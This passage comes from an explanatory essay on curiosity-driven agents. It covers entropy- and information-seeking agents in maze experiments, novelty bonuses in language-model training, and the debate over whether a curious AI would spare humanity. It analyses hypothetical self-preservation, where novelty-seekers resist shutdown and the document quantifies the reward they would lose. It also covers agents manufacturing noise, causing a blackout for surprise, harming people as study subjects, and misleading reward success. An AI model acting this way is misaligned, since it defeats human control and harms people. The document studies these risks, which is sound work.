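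In a test named "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a tile beside the starting position that produced random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Both entropy-seekers stayed at the tile, while the information-seeker explored the maze normally. Aslanides designed the maze to trap the entropy-seekers, so the result illustrates the theory but doesn't measure how often such traps occur.

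A second experiment had no noise tile. The researchers gave the agents two different sets of beliefs to start from. In one, the agent knew the map and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. In the other, it had to learn what each tile contained separately. These are the average shares of the reachable tiles that the agents had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs:

| Agent | Knows the map | Learns each tile |
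|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeking, −ξ(e) | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeking, surprisal | 65.9% | 72.7% |

The gap between the agents in the first column is weak evidence because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. Their behavior after finding the dispenser is more informative. The information-seeker had nothing left to learn, so every action was equally good and it wandered at random. The entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser, though it wasn't designed as a trap, because its output was the only remaining source of randomness, at 0.81 bits per step.

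The dispenser was also the only source of reward. Both entropy-seekers collected more reward on average than a reward-seeking agent with the same planner and beliefs. Aslanides found no good explanation for the reward-seeker's poor performance and leaves open the possibility of a bug. Someone who saw only the rewards would have mistaken the entropy-seekers for skilled reward collectors, just as the car trapped in Bank Heist seemed to be learning to rob banks.

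An agent that learns each tile separately still has more to learn after it finds the dispenser. The information-seeker walked past the dispenser and had covered over 90% of the maze after 100 steps.

The gap between the two entropy-seekers in that column probably comes from the planner. After 98 visits to an empty tile, the agent estimates the probability of a payout there at 1% or less. A payout would have a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, but it is so unlikely that it adds only about 0.07 bits to the average. The planner has to assume an upper limit on rewards, but surprisal has no upper limit. Aslanides suggests that a badly chosen limit leads the agent to seek events that will almost never happen.

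### Guarantees in the long run

Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in any deterministic world that a program can simulate, meaning that the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best possible policy with probability 1. Aslanides states a broader result for the information-seeker that also covers noisy worlds. According to Orseau and colleagues, the information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, so it doesn't have to try every action in every situation.

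These results measure each agent by its own reward, so an entropy-seeker that watches static forever may be doing as well as possible. They also compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. As Aslanides notes, once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy is optimal because none can do better. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that an agent will avoid traps, or that it will learn any particular thing by a given time.

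The proofs assume that the true world is on the agent's list, that the agent updates its weights exactly, and that it plans perfectly. Leike and Hutter show that a computer could not run such an agent. At best, a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, but nobody watching the program could tell when it had settled.

### From ideal agents to trained networks

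The difference between the two rewards does carry over to agents that aren't ideal, because it doesn't depend on which agent is learning. A larger network won't stop a prediction-error agent from watching noise.

The information-seeker's guarantees don't carry over as easily. Suppose again that an agent's only hypotheses are a fair coin and a two-headed coin, but that the real coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. The first tails rules out the two-headed coin. The agent is then certain that the coin is fair, and no later toss can change that. It stops investigating and never learns the simple pattern, because the pattern wasn't among its hypotheses. A trained network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but there are also rules that it can't represent or that its training won't find.

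Limited computation also weakens the result about the delusion box. A few lines of code can print numbers that look random. An ideal agent that wrote this code would know every number in advance, but a trained network might write it and still be unable to predict the output. If the network were rewarded for prediction error, the box would work like a television that never becomes familiar, and the network would have a reason to keep using it.

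Exact beliefs are impractical even in a tiny world. A 6 × 6 grid in which each tile is either empty or a wall has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many for the researchers to store, so the agents in AIXIjs used restricted sets of beliefs. By the formula in Aslanides's thesis, an information-seeker with 100 hypotheses needs on the order of 180 million operations to choose one move, compared with 1.8 million for a reward-seeker. Aslanides and colleagues write that short horizons make their agents short-sighted and their behavior erratic, and that the algorithms were not designed to be practical.

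Agents built on neural networks therefore have to estimate information gain indirectly, for example from how much several models disagree. Noise that an ideal information-seeker would ignore can still distort this estimate, as Hou and colleagues' car experiment showed.

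## What the observations suggest about autonomous agents told to seek novelty

Developers can train an agent to seek novelty by rewarding it for novelty, as researchers did with the curious agents in games and mazes. They can also tell an agent already trained on something else, such as human text, to seek novelty. The experiments with games, mazes and robots used agents trained on the reward, and an agent that is only told to seek novelty may behave quite differently.

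Those experiments suggest that trained novelty-seekers would resist being stopped, create surprises instead of learning about the world, and favor risky or complicated situations regardless of what people wanted. Each prediction holds only under certain conditions.

### Resisting a shutdown

When prediction error is the reward, the reward is never negative and ends when the agent is switched off. An agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore expect to lose reward by being switched off. An agent told to sort a warehouse loses nothing from a shutdown once the job is done, but one seeking novelty in the real world may never finish, because there is far more to discover there than in an Atari game.

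For this to produce resistance, the agent has to foresee the shutdown and know of an action that would prevent it. Its return has to count rewards that would have come after the shutdown, and continuing has to promise more novelty than stopping. Suppose someone will switch the agent off in 300 steps. This is how much discounted reward it stands to lose:

| Novelty if the agent keeps running | Discount factor | Reward lost |
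|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per step, forever | 0.999 | 741 |
| 1 unit per step, forever | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 1 unit at first, shrinking by 1% per step | 0.999 | 3.3 |

If disabling the off switch means giving up 10 units of novelty, only the far-sighted agent with an endless supply of novelty should do it. An agent watching random television has such a supply, so it could have more reason to resist being switched off than an agent that is learning something and running out of things to learn.

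The Breakout agents are weak evidence for any of this because they keep training after a reset, so they learn from many losses how much losing reduces their reward. A permanent shutdown ends both observation and training, so an agent that learns only by trial and error can't learn from its own shutdown that shutdown reduces its reward. It would have to work this out from a model of the world that includes its own hardware, read about it, or carry over a habit of avoidance from training.

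Which habit the agent carries over depends on how its training treated endings. With an end-of-episode signal, the future after "game over" has zero value, which is also the correct value for a permanent shutdown under this reward. An agent trained that way might avoid an off switch if the situation resembled the endings it had met. Without the signal, every ending the agent met was followed by a new episode. If it treated a shutdown as another reset, it would expect a replay with little novelty and underestimate how much future reward it would lose.

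Pausing an agent and restarting it later is closer to a reset. If the world changes during the pause, restarting may offer more novelty than continuing would, which would give the agent an incentive to cause the pause. A shutdown warning the agent had never seen could also attract it for a while, much as losing a life made RND's bonus spike.

Any agent with a long-range goal has a reason to keep running until it reaches the goal, so evidence that an agent avoided a shutdown wouldn't show that curiosity was the cause. For this argument, seeking novelty differs from other long-range goals only in that it has no natural end.

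### Manufacturing surprises

An agent with access to a computer can generate unpredictable input without a television. One command can print a megabyte of random numbers, which carries 8 million bits of surprisal. Learning something about chemistry takes equipment, time and failed experiments, so an agent rewarded for raw prediction error gets more reward for less effort by printing random numbers.

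The experiments support this prediction more directly than the other two, because researchers compared agents with and without a button that triggered noise. But the prediction applies mainly to agents driven by raw prediction error.

Rewarding learning progress instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent can also manufacture things to learn. The order of a shuffled deck of cards holds about 226 bits of information. An agent rewarded whenever its world model improves could shuffle a deck, study it until the model predicted every card, and shuffle again. Everything it learned would be true, and none of it would be useful after the next shuffle. (An ideal information-seeker that knew the shuffles were fair would treat each order as chance and gain nothing from it.)

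Creating surprises can also be a good way to learn. A chemist mixes two compounds to find out what happens. The important test is whether the agent's predictions improve for events it didn't stage, which researchers can measure separately from the reward. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, designed a similar task for agents built on language models. The agent freely explores a Linux computer, knowing that it will be quizzed about the system afterwards. An agent that spent its time generating random files would do badly. But the quiz also gives the agent a reason to explore, so a good result wouldn't show that it valued exploring for its own sake.

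### Favoring risk and complexity

The reward for novelty has no term for harm. Crowds, markets and wars stay hard to predict long after an agent has learned how doors and lamps work, and an agent that could influence them might get more reward by making them more chaotic. The agents that jumped over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge make this easy to imagine, although the danger may not have attracted them.

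The main reason to doubt the prediction is that complicated things often become simple when they break. A burned library, for example, holds fewer surprises than an intact one. Whether an agent gains by causing a disaster depends on whether the disaster produces more novelty than it destroys.

Suppose an agent that runs a power grid is rewarded only for surprise. Normal operation gives it 0.1 units of surprise per minute. A blackout would give it 5 units per minute for an hour, then nothing for a day while the grid is dead. Ignoring discounting, the blackout is worth 300 units and 25 hours of normal operation are worth 150, so the agent gains by causing the blackout. If normal operation gave 0.3 units per minute, it would be worth 450 and the agent would gain by keeping the grid running, but in neither case does its reward account for the people who need electricity.

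This makes "whatever people want" the soundest part of the prediction. An agent driven only by curiosity may protect or wreck what people value, and their wishes affect its reward only if they change what it observes. But developers usually add a novelty bonus to a task reward, so the outcome depends on how much weight novelty gets. Recent work on language models provides some numbers.

### Novelty bonuses in language models

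A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers can train it further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it when the final answer is correct. A common difficulty is that the model settles too early on one way of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers that the model itself was unlikely to write:

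B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Here π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. If r is the reward for correctness, the total reward is:

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

The constant α scales the bonus, κ limits its size and ω sets its weight. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1. A right answer then earns between 1 and 1.33, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67. A wrong answer can't earn more than a right one, however unusual it is. When r is zero, the bonus is also zero, so this formula couldn't train a curiosity-only model.

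The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks. They also varied how the bonus changed during training:

| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Shrinking in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Shrinking along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

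A constant bonus gave no benefit on average, and the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating. The best schedule removed the bonus before training ended, so the model spent the last stretch learning from correctness alone. These results support using novelty as a temporary aid to learning a task, but they are not evidence that it makes a good permanent goal.

The bonus also kept the model's confidence useful as a guide to whether it was right. In ordinary training, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared, whereas it remained with the bonus. Among wrong answers, those the model was confident in earn the smallest bonus, so they get the least reward.

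Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of future reward, each trained on a different part of the data. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.5 with four estimates and barely changed with two. Average disagreement fell during training, as a novelty measure should when the model keeps meeting similar problems. A simpler method, counting how often the model had written similar reasoning, failed because most answers fell into the same few groups.

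Degenerate novelty in these studies means strange text. Dai and colleagues cap their bonus because a model could otherwise earn reward for poor answers just because they were improbable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning steps to which it gave low probability, but adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens don't dominate the reward. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by inserting one bizarre word into a familiar argument. The cap and the penalty are precautions, not evidence that a model collapsed into nonsense.

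According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), ICM and RND, two curiosity methods from games, add a lot of complexity when the agent is a large language model because they need extra networks. The paper instead uses the model's own internal representation of each answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts this method by compressing each representation to 256 numbers and giving a larger bonus to answers whose representations point in directions few others in the batch share. The bonus has a weight of only 0.1 in the total reward.

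Unlike RND's bonus in a game, this kind of novelty depends on how much an answer differs from others written at the same time. One answer is therefore always the most unusual, even if the model has written similar ones in earlier batches. An agent rewarded this way would have no reason to leave a topic it had exhausted, as long as its attempts kept differing from each other.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 studies that add some form of exploration to this kind of training, one of which adapts RND. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses an RND-style error as a penalty instead of a bonus. When a program picks the best of several answers using a learned scoring model, an unfamiliar answer may get a high score by mistake, so the method penalizes answers unlike those it was trained on.

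None of these studies trained a language model on novelty alone, so they offer no counterpart to the curiosity-only agents in Breakout or Pong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* comes closest because its whole reward comes from the model's own outputs, but it adds the curiosity term to a reward for reasoning paths that agree with each other. These results therefore can't show whether a language model trained only on novelty would resist a shutdown, generate static or seek out danger.

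### Language models left to explore

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models without a task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. He described the agent in its instructions as built for "continuous exploration" and told it to do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which started the next cycle. Apart from that, it could only store and search memories and send messages to a human operator.

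Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, started with ant colonies, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark paths to avoid, wrote a simulation it had no means of running, and looked for bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending a message, but it began by reading its notes. In the other seven, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

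The choice of model predicted what an agent did better than the instruction to explore did. Agents carried out projects in all six runs with o3 and GPT-5, and turned to philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. But Szeider used settings that make a model choose its most likely words almost every time, so three runs of the same model were bound to be fairly similar. An agent with only a notebook and one correspondent also has little to investigate besides its own text. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data, which is the simplest explanation.

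In these runs, no agent tried to persist beyond its session or wrote negatively about its interrupted existence. One Opus agent concluded from a conversation with the operator that their exchange was finite, and wrote that wasted cycles couldn't be recovered, but it didn't try to prolong the exchange. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that novelty-seekers resist shutdown, because the agents weren't rewarded for novelty, the runs were short, and the agents' tools gave them no obvious way to keep running.

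In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents lived on Discord, a chat service. The paper counts a message as a reaction if anyone else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, the agents did almost nothing except react. The researchers then changed the setup, and spontaneous messages eventually became the majority. In May the researchers began giving the agents $15 a day to keep them running. The agents wrote less after that, but most of their messages were still spontaneous. How much a language-model agent does unprompted therefore seems to depend heavily on its surroundings, though a spontaneous message isn't necessarily a search for anything new.

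### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling such agents curious. They illustrate the difference between sampling and investigating with the example of an agent that studies a new material. An agent that only samples could generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent would predict what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, run the one most likely to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revise them before choosing the next experiment.

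The paper turns this into requirements for a curious agent. The agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what it can learn from them, and keep the improvement after the original observations are no longer in its working text. An agent with open-ended curiosity must also decide for itself what to investigate.

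The bonus that Dai and colleagues used isn't curiosity by this standard, because it measures how unlikely the model's own words were. The equivalent in a video game would be a reward for pressing unusual buttons, whatever happened on the screen. The bonus still improved the mathematics scores.

A language model can learn while it works without changing its weights, since its predictions often improve as observations accumulate in its working text. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the requirements to predict and to update. But the model doesn't choose actions in order to improve its predictions, and it loses what it learned when the text disappears. Written notes make the second limitation less serious, and the agents on the simulated island used files to keep techniques. The first limitation is a stronger objection. The paper cites a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues,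 which found that agents discover useful information in their surroundings and then fail to act on it.

Some systems come closer. WorldLLM, as Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works and revises them as it acts. It has no extrinsic reward, and it did better when it chose actions by prediction error than by a version of learning progress, which was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards its search for the size of the change. The curiosity reward doesn't train the language model in either system, and people supply the subject matter in both. So these systems can't show what a language model would be like if it had been trained with a curiosity reward.

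Amayuelas and colleagues also propose behavioral tests. In one, researchers give an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and check whether it prefers the most informative one. They then remove the intrinsic reward, which should make the preference disappear. This second step matters because an agent might choose the informative action out of habit or because human writers usually would.

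### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

The best-known claim about novelty as a goal comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The Decoder (2023) reported in April that Musk planned an AI that would seek to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people because they are an interesting part of the universe, and compared this to people sparing chimpanzees. When he launched the company xAI that July, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

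Musk explained the reasoning further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that to understand the universe "you have to be curious and you have to exist". This is close to the argument that a novelty-seeker would resist a shutdown, though Musk offers it as a reason for optimism. He added that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes, and that Mars is boring compared with Earth.

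Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that destroying humanity would provide material for only a few more robots, much like the rest, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned by watching people develop. He described this as probable, not certain.

That reply is the best version of the claim. Extinction can't be undone, so an AI that cared about information would have a reason not to destroy a source of it before learning what it could. Knowledge-seeking agents in theory avoid traps that would leave them little to learn, and the loss of humanity might be such a trap. But the argument depends on what the AI's reward treats as interesting:

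| Reward | What counts as interesting | When people lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Whatever the world model predicts badly | When something random is harder to predict |
| RND | Observations unlike earlier ones | When new people resemble those already seen |
| Learning progress or information gain | Whatever the agent is still learning from | When it has learned what it can, or learns faster elsewhere |

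An agent rewarded for prediction error would value people little compared with random numbers. If each word someone says carries 5 bits of surprisal, a megabyte of random numbers would give the agent as much reward as 1.6 million words, or 16 long novels. An agent rewarded through RND could satisfy its reward with endless varieties of artificial scenery. Rewards for learning progress and information gain fit Musk's argument best, but an agent with these rewards would value people only while it had more to learn about them.

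xAI's own summary of the launch event points to yet another goal. As reposted in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, it describes curiosity as minimizing the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. Taken literally, this is nearly the opposite of a prediction-error reward, because the AI would gain by being right and not by being surprised. It could then do well by making the world simpler, or by watching only things it already understood, as the prediction-seeking agent does with its delusion box. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes the same point about Musk's newer version. If an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to get right is "nowhere".

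Even an AI that found people more interesting than anything else might not treat them well. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) observes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. The essay suggests that a curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a comparison group, or scan everyone and replace them with simulations that need few resources. The AI might also be most interested in something people care little about, such as how fingerprints form. An agent rewarded for information about people might get most of it from a small captive population or a good recording.

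*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that happy, healthy and free people use a lot of resources, and that an AI that cared most about truth could produce more of it by using those resources in other ways. Mowshowitz adds that Musk compares humanity with rocks and identical robots, whereas an AI that maximizes something would compare humanity with every alternative. If the AI wanted variety, it could build robots that differed from each other.

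These replies are persuasive against the claim that curiosity would be enough to protect people. They are less persuasive as forecasts, because nobody knows how much a very capable AI could learn from people or what it would give up by leaving them alone, and simulating humans might take more resources than the Astral Codex Ten essay assumes. The replies also depend on the assumption that the AI maximizes its reward with nothing else to hold it back. Musk's argument depends on it too, so rejecting the assumption wouldn't defend his argument.

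Another objection is that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring ruins in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. But it might really value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might also find random noise more interesting than people. In Bank Heist, the curious agent's score rose while its car was trapped, which is a small real example of misleading success.

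The essay also considers whether developers could control such an AI. If they train it to follow orders, they can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. But if curiosity is its only goal, an order to stop is just another event it may find interesting. Musk said in the February interview that people couldn't keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values would have to be right from the start.

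More recently, Musk has suggested a goal that mentions people directly. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview released on December 1, 2026, he proposed that AI could aim to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This resembles empowerment, applied to people instead of the agent. The goal may have its own problems, but it no longer depends on people remaining interesting.

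### Exploring without valuing novelty

All of these arguments assume that a capable AI would be curious for its own sake. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that it needn't be. On this view, curiosity is a behavior like any other, which an agent learns when exploring helps it get reward. Exploring is worthwhile only if the world contains something new the agent can use, the agent remembers what it finds, and it will be around long enough to benefit.

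Suppose such an agent delivers parcels by a road that earns 10 per trip. Another road, which it has never tried, earns either 12 or 5 per trip, with equal probability. The new road earns 8.5 on average, so an agent with one trip left should ignore it. With more trips left, the agent can try the new road once and then use whichever road is better, which earns an average of 11 per trip from then on. Over n trips, the expected total is 8.5 + 11(n − 1), which exceeds 10n if there are at least three trips. The agent therefore explores when enough trips remain to make it worthwhile, without any reward for novelty, and stops exploring once it knows both roads.

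Branwen adds that animals need curiosity partly because of limits that software doesn't share. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, whereas a robot can start with an earlier robot's trained network. A large group of robots can also explore even if none of them is curious. Each robot would look stubborn to an observer, because it follows one guess about the world until the guess succeeds or fails, but all of them learn from the result.

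The case against Branwen's view is that a novelty bonus may be the easiest way to train a capable agent, even if the finished agent could do without it. Agents in mazes with distant goals often found nothing until researchers added a bonus, and Dai and colleagues got better mathematics scores with one. An agent trained this way might keep seeking novelty after the bonus is gone. But the best schedule in Dai and colleagues' study removed the bonus before training ended. Learning from many other people's explorations, as a language model does when it trains on human text, may also make the bonus less necessary.

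If Branwen is right, an agent that explores well may have no reason to watch a random television or to keep people around because they are interesting. It would still have a reason to avoid a shutdown until its task was done. Researchers could test whether an agent explores only for its task by offering it information that can't help with that task, such as the contents of a sealed box. An agent that explores only for its task should leave the box shut if opening it takes any time or other resources, while a novelty-seeker should be willing to spend some to see inside.
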